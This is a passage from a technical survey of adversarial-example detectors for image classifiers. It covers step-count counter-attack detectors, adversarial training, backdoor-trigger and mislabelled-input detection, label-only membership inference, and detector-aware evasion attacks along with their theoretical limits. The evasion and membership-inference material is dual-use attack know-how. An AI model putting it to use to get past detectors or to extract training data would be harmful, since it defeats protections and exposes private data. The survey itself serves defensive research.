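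Benz and colleagues also counted the queries needed by an attack that uses them to estimate gradients. Successful attacks took an average of 743 queries on ResNet-50, 1,307 on the pre-trained ViT-B and 2,558 on the pre-trained ViT-L. These averages leave out failed attacks, so they understate the number of queries needed on networks where the attack often failed, such as Mixer-B, where it succeeded for only 41% of images.

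Benz and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the shorter distances of convolutional networks. They trained three small networks to tell a single image of a vertical stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. The CW attack needed a change of size 12.6 on the convolutional network, 25.1 on a fully connected one and 27.8 on a transformer. On the convolutional network, the change was a pattern of stripes repeated across the whole image, because the network responds to a stripe wherever it appears. Each repetition adds to the score, so a small change per pixel can reduce the margin quickly. The exact sizes are unreliable, since another attack gave 60.0 for the same transformer. Benz and colleagues also called the link vague.

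The comparison doesn't include VGG or DenseNet. The closest evidence for DenseNet is the test by Wu and colleagues, which detected CW examples less well on DenseNet-121 than on ResNet-50. That test used gradient directions rather than distances, so it doesn't show which network has higher step counts.

No published study seems to compare BIM step counts on convolutional networks and transformers, with separate distributions for benign and adversarial inputs. The PGD figures allow a rough inference for benign images. If BIM used steps of 0.05 of a brightness level and measured the same distances as PGD, a cut-off of two steps would flag 31% of benign images on ResNet-50 but only 15% on the pre-trained ViT-B. With steps of a whole brightness level, the first step would be the same as FGSM at that size, which moved about 89% of correctly classified images across the boundary on ResNet-50 and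 63% on the pre-trained ViT-B. Those images would all have a count of one, so the count could not rank them. A proper comparison could use the design of *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), which trained 25 copies of each architecture from different random starts and recorded an input margin for every training and test image.

### Training for robustness

Ordinary training can lower the loss without moving the boundary, because multiplying all the logits by ten makes every correct prediction more confident. Adversarial training removes this shortcut. For a linear classifier with margin m, the worst change of L∞ size ε leaves a margin of m − ε‖w‖₁. With m = 1.5, ‖w‖₁ = 30 and ε = 0.08, that margin is −0.9, so the altered input is misclassified. Multiplying the weights by ten makes it −9, which increases the loss. To make the worst-case margin positive, training has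 to raise m/‖w‖₁, the input's L∞ distance from the boundary, above ε.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the effect on two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training with changes of L2 size 0.5. For 100 benign test images that both networks classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that crossed the boundary. Dividing the accuracies they report at each distance by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of benign images within that distance of the boundary:

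| L2 distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 97% |

A threshold of 0.25 would flag 12% of benign images on the adversarially trained network and almost all of them on the other network, which has the same architecture and higher accuracy (95.3% against 90.8%).

Adversarial training should make detection by distance easier because it moves the decision boundary away from benign images, while a primary attack that stops at the boundary still produces examples close to it. A threshold of 0.1 would then catch the same examples with a false positive rate of 5% instead of 46%.

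Adversarial training also limits attacks that continue past the boundary. If an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5 in the L2 norm, the straight line from the adversarial example back to the original crosses the boundary, so the example lies within 0.5 of it. On the adversarially trained network, 72% of the benign images are farther away than that. If these measurements were exact, distance would give an AUROC of at least 0.72 against any attack with this budget. On the ordinary network, every benign image is within 0.5 of the boundary, so there is no such minimum. A working detector doesn't have this guarantee on either network, because the distances it measures with a BIM counter-attack can be wrong.

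Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 had similar distances. With adversarial training, the distances were larger on the WideResNet, but the two networks' training settings also differed. On MNIST, measurements for the same image varied less across five copies of a network trained from different random starts than measurements on a single copy varied across images. Retraining with the same recipe should therefore shift the threshold less than changing the recipe does.

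In ordinary networks, the distance also depends on the images. A distance of 2 covered about 98% of benign images on MNIST, while 0.25 covered the same share on CIFAR-10. Pixels near the limits of their range made the MNIST search harder.

Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. BIM measures distance most accurately when the gradient changes little along its path, so its iteration counts should follow distance more closely on adversarially trained networks, though Paiton and colleagues did not run BIM. On the ordinary ResNet-50, a poor choice of direction matters less than one might expect, since 89% of images crossed the boundary within 0.25 even along the tenth direction they found, which was at right angles to the previous nine.

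Durgule used step counts to compare one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per network. The counts separated the networks by robustness more clearly than two other measurements of the attack's path, the rise in loss and the similarity of successive gradients. Each of those measurements was similar across the two adversarially trained networks, even though the networks' accuracy under attack differed substantially. Durgule set the step size to a quarter of the box radius ε, so steps were twice as long at ε = 0.2 as at ε = 0.1. Step counts at the two radii are not comparable without correcting for this difference.

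Training without adversarial examples can also increase the distance from inputs to the decision boundary. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) used a loss based on an approximation of this distance. On CIFAR-10, this loss raised the average distance for test images, in the approximation's own units, from about 70 with the usual cross-entropy loss to about 100.

Distance from the decision boundary can change late in training even when accuracy does not. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, describe "delayed robustness", in which networks begin to withstand attacks long after their test accuracy levels off. They link it to massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. They observed both together in ResNet-18, vision transformers and language models. Two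 checkpoints of one network with equal accuracy could therefore need different detection thresholds.

To test the link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations of a small vision transformer to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 38.8%. The attack therefore reached a boundary within its budget for more images, so step counts for benign inputs would probably fall too, although the team did not measure them. Removing the large activations also cut accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so general damage to the network may explain part of the drop. An owner who clips large activations to compress a network should at least recheck the detector's threshold.

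### Refitting the threshold and moving a detector

The simplest way to compare counts across networks is to convert each one to a Z-score or percentile relative to benign counts on the same network. Flagging inputs whose counts fall below the benign 10th percentile gives about 10% false positives on any network, but the detection rate still depends on how far the adversarial counts lie below the benign ones. With the same Z-score threshold, Zhao and colleagues' ensemble caught far fewer FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

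Refitting a rule that uses only benign inputs is quick. At about one second per image, running BIM on 1,000 benign CIFAR-10 images takes about 17 minutes. If the owner sets the threshold at the tenth percentile of the resulting iteration counts, the true false positive rate will usually be between 8% and 12%. With only 100 images, it could easily be 5% or 15%.

The calibration images should be held out from training. Zhao and colleagues' GoogLeNet classified 99.7% of its training images correctly, against 90.5% of test images, so its training images are probably farther from the boundary. A threshold fitted to them would be too high for new images and would cause extra false alarms. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measures average DeepFool distances separately for training and test images after every epoch, but its averages include only successful attacks.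 For a detector, it is better to record failed runs at the cap than to drop them, since dropping them would remove many of the benign images farthest from the boundary.

Some of those failed runs give little information about distance. Wang and colleagues give an example in which PGD got stuck and used all 50 steps, so the step count made the image look robust. If this happens more often on one network than on another, refitting the threshold won't remove the error.

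Further training also makes new measurements necessary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* recomputes its step counts on the current network as training proceeds.

The nearest-neighbour rule takes more work to transfer to a new network, because it also needs step counts from adversarial examples, and examples made for the old network may not fool the new one. Benz and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a seven-step attack. ResNet-18 misclassified 80.6% of them, but the pre-trained ViT-B misclassified only 17.7%, including images it would have misclassified anyway. Someone who replaces a convolutional network with a transformer would therefore have to make most of the adversarial examples again.

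Detectors that use a network's internal values are harder still to reuse, because a new network can produce values with different dimensions and meanings. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) propose a way to keep part of such a detector. Their method condenses the values at several layers into short lists of numbers and uses a small graph network to learn how the lists relate to each other in benign and adversarial inputs. When the classifier changes, the graph network stays fixed, and new connecting layers learn to translate the new classifier's values into the form the graph network takes as input, guided by the old classifier's values for the same input.

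Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested transferring a detector between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices. They used three data sets and four attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together. Across all the tests, the transferred detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch on the new classifier. The advantage was larger for transfers between different network families and when there were enough data for the new classifier. With very little data, training from scratch remained competitive.

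They did not test a detector based on step counts. Such a detector needs less adaptation to a new network because its input is a single number, defined the same way on every network. Its owner can set a new threshold by measuring the step counts of benign inputs on the new network, but still has to test how well that threshold catches attacks.

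## Difficult, mislabelled, backdoored and memorised inputs

A low step count means that a small change to the input alters the predicted class. Tampering can cause this, but so can an untidy digit. A high count also has several possible causes, including a backdoor planted during training.

### Hard benign inputs

Suppose someone redraws a clear 4 in small stages until it is a clear 9. The network's answer has to change at some stage, and a digit that could be either is likely to lie near that point. The network's top two logits for such a digit are close together, so BIM needs few steps to change the answer.

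Many misclassified benign inputs are also close to the boundary, because the correct class often loses by only a small margin. The counter-attack then quickly restores the correct class, as it does with an adversarial example. Inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence can lie far from the boundary.

Zhao and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs similar to adversarial examples and had reused the same detectors for them. An out-of-distribution input might be a photograph of a dog given to a network that only knows breeds of cat. Zhao and colleagues left misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs out of their study because the images and labels were correct.

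This choice affects the false positive rates. The network had correctly classified all the benign ImageNet photographs in their tests, but its accuracy was only 77.4%. Their Z-score ensemble flagged 11.8% of them. If it also flagged half of the misclassified photographs (an assumed figure), the overall false positive rate would be 0.774 × 11.8% + 0.226 × 50%, or about 20%. An owner could reduce the rate by calibrating on all benign inputs, including misclassified ones, but the lower threshold would miss more attacks.

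An alarm on a misclassified input can still be useful, because the network's answer is wrong. It counts as a false positive only if the detector is meant to find tampering.

### Three kinds of abnormal input

The journal article *Attack as Detection* extends the original step-count detector from adversarial examples to backdoored and mislabelled inputs. A backdoored input carries a trigger, such as a small white square. An attacker has trained the network to assign a chosen class to any image with the trigger and to classify other images normally. A mislabelled input is an unaltered image whose label in the data set is wrong.

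Zhao and colleagues compared CLEVER scores on two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one clean and one with a backdoor planted by the BadNets method.

| Digits | Network | Average score | Relative to normal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clean | 0.0069 | 1 |
| Mislabelled, measured from the assigned label | Clean | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled, measured from the predicted label | Clean | 0.0070 | 1.01 |
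| Normal | Backdoored | 0.0098 | 1 |
| Backdoored | Backdoored | 0.0200 | 2.04 |

Backdoored digits were about twice as far from the boundary as normal ones, whereas adversarial digits on the clean network were closer than normal ones. Mislabelled digits were at a normal distance when it was measured from the predicted class, since they are ordinary images that the network often classifies correctly. They scored very low when distance was measured from the assigned label, partly because that distance is defined as zero whenever the network predicts another class.

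Zhao and colleagues published no step counts for backdoored or mislabelled inputs. They inferred from the CLEVER scores that the step counts would differ in the same way.

### Why a trigger can increase the distance

A backdoor trigger has to work on almost any image, so its effect must outweigh the features of even the clearest images. On a typical image, its effect is therefore larger than necessary.

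Suppose a linear network distinguishes birds from frogs. A typical bird photograph has a margin of 6 logits, and the clearest has 15. The backdoor trigger turns nine black pixels white, and training has given each a weight of 2 towards "frog". Together they shift the score by 18, enough to change the answer for every bird. The typical photograph goes from a margin of 6 for "bird" to a margin of 12 for "frog".

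If the L1 norm of all the weights is 78, the L∞ distance doubles from 6/78 = 0.077 to 12/78 = 0.154. With α = 0.005, BIM takes 16 steps for the clean photograph and 31 for the backdoored one. BIM changes each pixel too little to erase the trigger. The nine white pixels have fallen only from 1 to about 0.85 when the class changes.

Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, tested this idea with six triggers on five image collections. They compared certified radii, which are distances within which the class stays the same, estimated by adding Gaussian noise. The table gives the average for clean images and the range of averages across the six triggers:

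| Images | Clean | Lowest with a trigger | Highest with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.308 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.103 | 0.893 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.308 | 0.239 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.255 | 0.651 | 0.893 |
| Flower102 | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.893 |

The backdoored images had the larger average radius in 29 of the 30 combinations, all except one trigger on traffic signs. Several averages are 0.893 with almost no variation between images, so those estimates probably reached the method's upper limit. An image can resist random noise and still be close to the boundary, so these radii do not directly predict how many steps BIM will take.

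A backdoor may also change the distances of clean images. According to *Odyssey* (2020), networks with a backdoor that maps many classes to one had smaller average margins than clean networks. Zhao and colleagues' two MNIST networks showed the opposite difference, as normal digits scored higher on the backdoored one.

### Detecting backdoored inputs

Flagging high step counts instead of low ones would be slow, because the counter-attack would need many steps on backdoored inputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore run only two BIM steps and record the largest output of a chosen hidden layer, which they expect a trigger to keep high. The detector's owner takes the same measurement on normal inputs and sets the threshold from the highest values. With 1,000 normal inputs and an accepted false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest value.

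The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for this rule and two earlier detectors. Activation clustering groups inputs by their hidden-layer values and needs backdoored examples for training. *STRIP* (2019) blends each input with other images and checks whether the predicted class stays unusually stable.

| Backdoor attack | Two BIM steps | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.957 |
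| PhysicalBA | 0.966 | 0.928 | 0.835 |
| ISSBA | 0.969 | 1.000 | below 0.5 |
| WaNet | 0.910 | 0.810 | below 0.5 |
| TUAP | 0.968 | 0.859 | below 0.5 |

STRIP did worst on the three attacks whose triggers are less visible or less regular than a fixed square. Against BadNets, at a false positive rate of 1%, the two-step rule caught 99.4% of backdoored traffic signs, 99.6% of backdoored MNIST digits and 97.4% of backdoored CIFAR-10 images. When Zhao and colleagues used only 100 normal images to set the threshold for a 1% rate, the actual false positive rates were 3.6% for traffic signs, 1.4% for MNIST and 1.1% for CIFAR-10.

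These results are good, but they do not directly test boundary distance, because the rule uses a hidden-layer value and does not require the attack to change the class. Zhao and colleagues did not report how well the same value works before any BIM steps, so the counter-attack's contribution is unclear. They also assume that the owner already suspects a backdoor in the network.

### Finding wrong labels

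For mislabelled images, Zhao and colleagues combine the step count with p, the probability that the network gives to the assigned label. They count steps from the predicted class and treat the lowest scores as the most suspicious:

score = steps + p, if the prediction matches the label

score = p + λ/steps, if it does not

They set λ, which controls the weight of the step count in the second formula, to 1. The following invented images all have the label "frog":

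| Prediction | Steps | p for "frog" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Frog | 3 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Frog | 60 | 0.99 | 60.99 |

The first image is probably a mislabelled cat, because the network's prediction is hard to change. The second is more likely a frog that the network has misclassified. A long distance from the decision boundary is therefore evidence against the label when the prediction differs from it, and evidence for the label when they match.

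The scoring strongly favours disagreements between the prediction and the label. With λ = 1, the second formula gives at most 1.5, while the first gives more than 2 whenever BIM needs at least two steps. If the network predicts a mislabelled image's wrong label, that image will therefore usually rank below all the images on which the prediction and label differ.

Zhao and colleagues compared their step-count method with CleanLab, which uses the network's class probabilities. On MNIST, each method's 100 suspect images included 10 confirmed label errors. On CIFAR-10, the step-count method found 11 among 300 suspects and CleanLab found 10. The comparison may favour CleanLab, because the list of confirmed errors came from images that CleanLab had flagged and crowd workers had checked. An error that only the step-count method found would count as a false alarm.

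In a test without this problem, Zhao and colleagues gave 1,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels. Of the 1,000 images the step-count method ranked as most suspect, 88% were mislabelled, compared with 86.1% for CleanLab. The step-count method took 0.92 seconds per image and CleanLab took 0.046 seconds, though speed matters less when checking a stored data set.

Hard images also cause false alarms when the classifier's margin is used to find wrong labels. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) lists the margin among several signs of a wrong label and warns that any of them can flag correctly labelled points. Deleting these points can remove information about where the boundary should be.

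### Training images and membership inference

Training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training examples. A network that overfits can also bend the boundary around individual training images without moving it as far from new ones.

An attacker can use this difference to decide whether an input was in the training set, which is called membership inference. For example, if a hospital trained a network only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

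In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used only a model's predicted labels to infer whether an input was in its training set. They estimated each input's L2 distance from the decision boundary with HopSkipJump and classified the input as a training example if the distance exceeded a threshold. The attacker knows each input's true label, so they could identify misclassified inputs and assign them a distance of zero.

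A simpler attack treats every correctly classified input as a training example and every misclassified one as new. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

On CIFAR-100, this attack was 83.5% accurate, which means the network was 67 percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones. Boundary distance raised the attack's accuracy to 88.0%, so most of its success came from heavy overfitting that was visible without measuring distance. On MNIST, boundary distance raised accuracy from 53.2% to 57.8%.

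Hiding or altering the network's confidence scores did not stop the distance attack. One such defence cut the accuracy of a confidence-based attack on MNIST to 50%, which is chance, but left the distance attack at 57.8%. Only strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example, consistently reduced the leak, though both could lower the network's accuracy.

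Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured how far training images and new images lie from the decision boundary. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump changed training images by an average L2 distance of 1.08 and new images by 0.11. They also computed certified radii, which were larger for training images in all but one of 24 combinations of network and dataset, though the gap was often much smaller.

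Later studies confirmed that the signal exists but found raw distance unreliable. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that earlier attacks using untargeted HopSkipJump missed the best boundary distance for more than half of the inputs. *XposedMIA* (2026) reports that new inputs are sometimes farther from the boundary than training examples, so its attack first uses known examples to choose whether larger or smaller distances count as suspicious.

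An easy image can be far from the boundary without being in the training set, which makes it harder to infer membership from distance. The distance-based attack in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) therefore compares an input's distance on the target network with its distances on reference networks. An input that is far from the boundary on all of them is probably just easy. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) instead focuses on inputs near the boundary, where unusual confidence is more likely to come from memorisation.

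### What a detector can claim from distance

A high step count can come from an easy or memorised image, a backdoor trigger, a primary attack that ran deep into the wrong class, or a failed gradient. A detector that flags only low counts accepts all of these, but if it also flagged high counts, it would flag some of the network's most clear-cut benign inputs.

A low count is hard to interpret when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example where 1 input in 1,000 was adversarial. With the same false positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 95%, 100,000 inputs would produce 95 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 106 would be real. An alarm would still raise the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 0.94%.

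The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. Membership inference has a similar problem, so *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) reports detection at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. But *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks, including those based on boundary distance, find few members at low false positive rates.

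Zhao and colleagues' strictest MNIST settings come closer to this target. When three of their four counter-attacks had to agree, about 1 alarm in 8 would be real at the measured detection and false positive rates. Requiring all four to agree produced no false alarms on 1,000 benign digits, but with a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, only 1 alarm in 5 would be real.

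A small distance to the decision boundary shows that the network's answer is easy to change, provided the counter-attack actually changed it. That can justify a second check or a request for another image. Concluding that the image was tampered with requires other evidence, such as a clean copy of the image or a record of where it came from.

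## What remains when the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector flags inputs close to the decision boundary can aim for an adversarial example that lies farther from it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the detector still helps even if such an attacker can get past it, because moving the example deeper into the wrong class takes a larger change to the input, and a large enough change becomes visible to people or to another kind of detector.

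### The smallest change that passes

If the detector measures distances exactly, geometry sets a lower limit on how much the attacker must change the image. Suppose the original image is at distance d from the boundary, and the detector flags every input at distance t or less. If the detector accepts an adversarial example, everything within t of that example belongs to the wrong class. This includes the point at distance t along the straight line from the example back to the original. Because that point is in the wrong class, it is at least d from the original. The attacker's change must therefore be at least d + t, compared with d when there is no detector.

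The extra change needed to evade the detector can be small. If the threshold t flags a tenth of benign inputs, it is smaller than the original image's distance d from the boundary for nine originals in ten. If the boundary is flat, a change just over d + t is enough, so passing the detector less than doubles the necessary change for those images. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured, the tenth percentile of the distances is roughly 0.2 and the median roughly 0.85. With t at 0.2 and a flat boundary, the minimum change for a median image would rise from 0.85 to 1.05, or by about a quarter. Lowering t to reduce false positives makes the extra change smaller still.

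The larger change need not be visible either. On Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, 98% of benign images were within an L2 distance of 0.25 of the boundary. A change of twice that distance, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about two brightness levels. The argument about visibility therefore holds only for a network whose boundary is already far from benign images.

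If the boundary is curved, the attacker may need a perturbation much larger than d + t. When the wrong class forms only a narrow protrusion near the original, that protrusion may contain no point as far as t from the boundary. Experiments can't establish the true minimum perturbation, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound. The lower bound of d + t also assumes that the detector measures distance exactly. BIM can miss a nearby crossing, so an example closer than t to the boundary may still pass a BIM-based detector.

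### Step counts combined with other defences

Zhao and colleagues considered two families of attack on their detector. One would try to raise the step count directly. They judged this infeasible and did not run it, because the count has no gradient to follow and a gradient-free search would have to run the counter-attack at every trial. Their timings weaken the second reason. On CIFAR-10, running BIM to the 35-step cut-off takes about half a second, so a thousand trials would take under ten minutes, though a thousand may not be enough.

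The other family raises the count indirectly by increasing the confidence parameter κ. Zhao and colleagues ran this attack with κ from 0 to 20 against a Z-score detector that used only BIM, and in each test they combined the detector with a second defence.

On MNIST, the second defence was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce benign images. It flags an image that it reproduces badly, which tends to happen after a large change. The attacker could change each digit by an L2 distance of up to 8.4. The step count caught every adversarial example up to κ = 15 and about 97% at κ = 20. The autoencoder missed about 21% at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20. Together, the two defences reduced the attack's success rate from 100% without any defence to 0% at every setting.

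On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues and limited the L2 change to 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10 and never at κ = 15 or above, because it could not reach the required confidence within that limit. The detector caught all the examples at κ = 0, where the network was weakest. With both defences, the attack never succeeded more than 3% of the time.

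The CIFAR-10 result fits the distortion argument well. Adversarial training increases d, the detector adds t, and a fixed budget makes it hard for the attacker to cover both. But both defenses also increase errors on benign inputs. The detector's threshold is meant to flag a tenth of them, and Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified 12.8% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for their undefended one.

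The MNIST result is harder to interpret. At κ = 20, the change in Zhao and colleagues' example digit was about twice as large as at κ = 0, which suggests an average change of about 3.4, well under half the budget. The attack therefore reached the upper limit on κ before it used up the budget. It also varied only κ, so it did not directly try to evade the autoencoder. Marro and Lombardi recount that the autoencoder came from MagNet, a defence that Carlini and Wagner had already broken in 2017. They also cite 2017 work by Warren He and others showing that attackers can fool ensembles of weak defences.

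### The cost of evading a gradient-norm detector

A test from 2018 gives a measured price for evasion. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, estimated an image's distance from misclassification as

distance ≈ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖

where ℓ(x) is the loss for the true class and ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the network misclassifies the image. With a loss of 0.2, an ℓ₀ of 0.8 and a gradient norm of 2, the estimate is 0.3. This is nearly the same ratio that determines BIM's step count, a margin divided by a gradient.

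Their detector uses only the gradient. It can't compute the loss, because it doesn't know the true class, so it takes the gradient of the network's outputs and flags the image if the norm exceeds 2.45. This needs no run of an attack. Finlay and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network, including against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) that they designed to avoid detection:

| Images | Flagged | Median L2 change |
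|---|---|---|
| Benign | 6% | – |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack (label-only) | 100% | 0.36 |
| CW | 100% | 0.34 |
| CW, designed to avoid detection | 22% | 0.81 |

The detector-aware attack escaped detection 78% of the time. Its median change to the input was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for ordinary CW, which is a closer comparison than the one Finlay and colleagues make with PGD (0.31). Evading the detector therefore made the change about 2.4 times as large. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the change grew by the same factor when κ rose from 0 to 8.

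So the detector forced the attacker to make larger changes, but the attacker could usually still succeed. Finlay and colleagues describe an L2 change of 0.1 as just visible. By that standard, the ordinary attacks were already visible, and the detector made no difference to whether a person could notice them. The median distance was only 0.09 on an undefended network of the same design, so the network in the detection test must have been one that Finlay and colleagues had trained to resist small changes. That training appears to have increased the size of the change needed more than the detector did.

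### From robust detection to robust classification

These experiments cover only particular attacks, but a theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows what it would mean for a detector to withstand every attack up to a given size. Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either names a class or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the image correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the right class or rejects the altered image.

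From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. It works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the input. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for a point that it accepts, and return the class of that point.
3. If there is no such point, return a random class.

Suppose the system is robust to changes of up to ε on some image, and an attacker changes that image by at most ε/2. If the system accepts the altered image, its answer is right. If it rejects the altered image, the search must find an accepted image within ε/2, because the original image is one. Any image it finds is within ε of the original image, so the system's answer there is also right. The new classifier can therefore fail at ε/2 only on images where the original system fails at ε.

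Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search in the second step would take far too long on a real network for the classifier to be practical. But the classifier needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. Adversarial training achieves perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation could help.

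The theorem gives a way to check published claims. A system fails on at most the sum of its false positive rate, its missed attacks and its ordinary classification errors. Subtracting this sum from 100% gives the robust accuracy that the detector's results imply, which Tramèr compares with the best classifier then available at half the distance. For 12 of 14 published detectors, at least one claim implied a classifier better than any known. The table shows four detectors already described:

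| Detector | Images and size of change | Implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr says the implausible claims arose mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed attacks. A detector with a plausible claim may not be robust either. Roth and colleagues' figure is below that of the best classifier, but Marro and Lombardi note that other researchers fooled Roth and colleagues' detector in the same year.

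Zhao and colleagues' detector is not in the survey, but the same arithmetic applies to their combined defences. On CIFAR-10, a false positive rate of 10%, 3% missed attacks and 12.8% ordinary errors imply a robust accuracy of at least 74% against L2 changes of 1.6, and therefore a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at 0.8. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at 0.85. The implied 74% is high but not absurd, and it may be an overestimate, because the 3% is the attack's success rate at any single value of κ, and a real attacker could try several values on each image.

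On MNIST the claim is much less believable. Even if we allow 15% for false positives and ordinary errors, stopping every attack of size 8.4 would imply that a classifier could reach 85% robust accuracy at 4.2. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 0% robust accuracy at 4.45. Tramèr points out that a change of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. With a budget near that size, an attacker could often replace the image with a genuine digit of another class, which either detector would be unlikely to flag. The 0% success rate must therefore apply only to the attack that Zhao and colleagues chose, not to every attack within their budget.

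The theorem is relevant only when someone takes detection rates on fixed attacks as evidence of protection against all attacks. It does not invalidate those rates or show that a BIM-based detector must fail.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, using a detector that tests boundary distance. The detector is built from a classifier that is robust at ε/2, and it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier assigns to a different class. Suppose an attacker changes an image by at most ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong class. The midpoint between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. Because the detector accepted the altered image, the midpoint has the same wrong class, so the classifier was not robust at ε/2 on the original. This is the d + t limit again, with d and t both at least ε/2.

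Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a proven accuracy of 39% against L∞ changes of 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and others had 37% against changes of 8/255. When the changes were twice as large, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

### Counter-attacks with exact distances

Marro and Lombardi analysed an idealised detector that flags an input whenever an exact attack finds a different class within ε of it. No adversarial example within ε of its original can pass. The original has a different class and is itself within ε of the example, so the exact attack will find that the class can change. (The theorem as printed refers to attacks of radius "greater than or equal to" ε, but the explanation after it shows that it means radii up to ε.)

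The guarantee holds even if the original is right next to the boundary, but the detector may then flag the original too. To cover L2 changes of up to 0.5, it would flag 28% of benign images on Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50. Tramèr's detector needs a radius of only 0.25 for the same coverage and would flag 12%. Both percentages are computed as if the measured distances were exact.

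The guarantee also extends to other norms, sometimes with a smaller radius. A detector that covers L2 changes of up to 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image also covers L∞ changes of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, because any change within that L∞ limit has an L2 size of at most 0.5.

For changes larger than ε, Marro and Lombardi give a result about computational difficulty instead. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes very long. Attacking a ReLU network is in NP because running the network once on an altered image shows whether the class has changed. They prove that this problem is also NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, since a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula.

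Evading the exact detector is a different kind of problem. The attacker has to find an altered image x′ with a wrong class such that every point within ε of x′ has that same class:

there is an x′ such that, for all x″ within ε of x′, the class of x″ equals the class of x′

Here even checking one candidate is hard, because it requires proving that no nearby input is classified differently. Problems of this form belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. Marro and Lombardi prove that evading the detector with a change larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Finding weights that make a network robust on even a single image is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An exact counter-attack therefore shifts the harder problem from the defender, who has it during training, to the attacker.

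This is a worst-case result. Evasion is very hard for some networks and images, but that may not be true of the networks people train. Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

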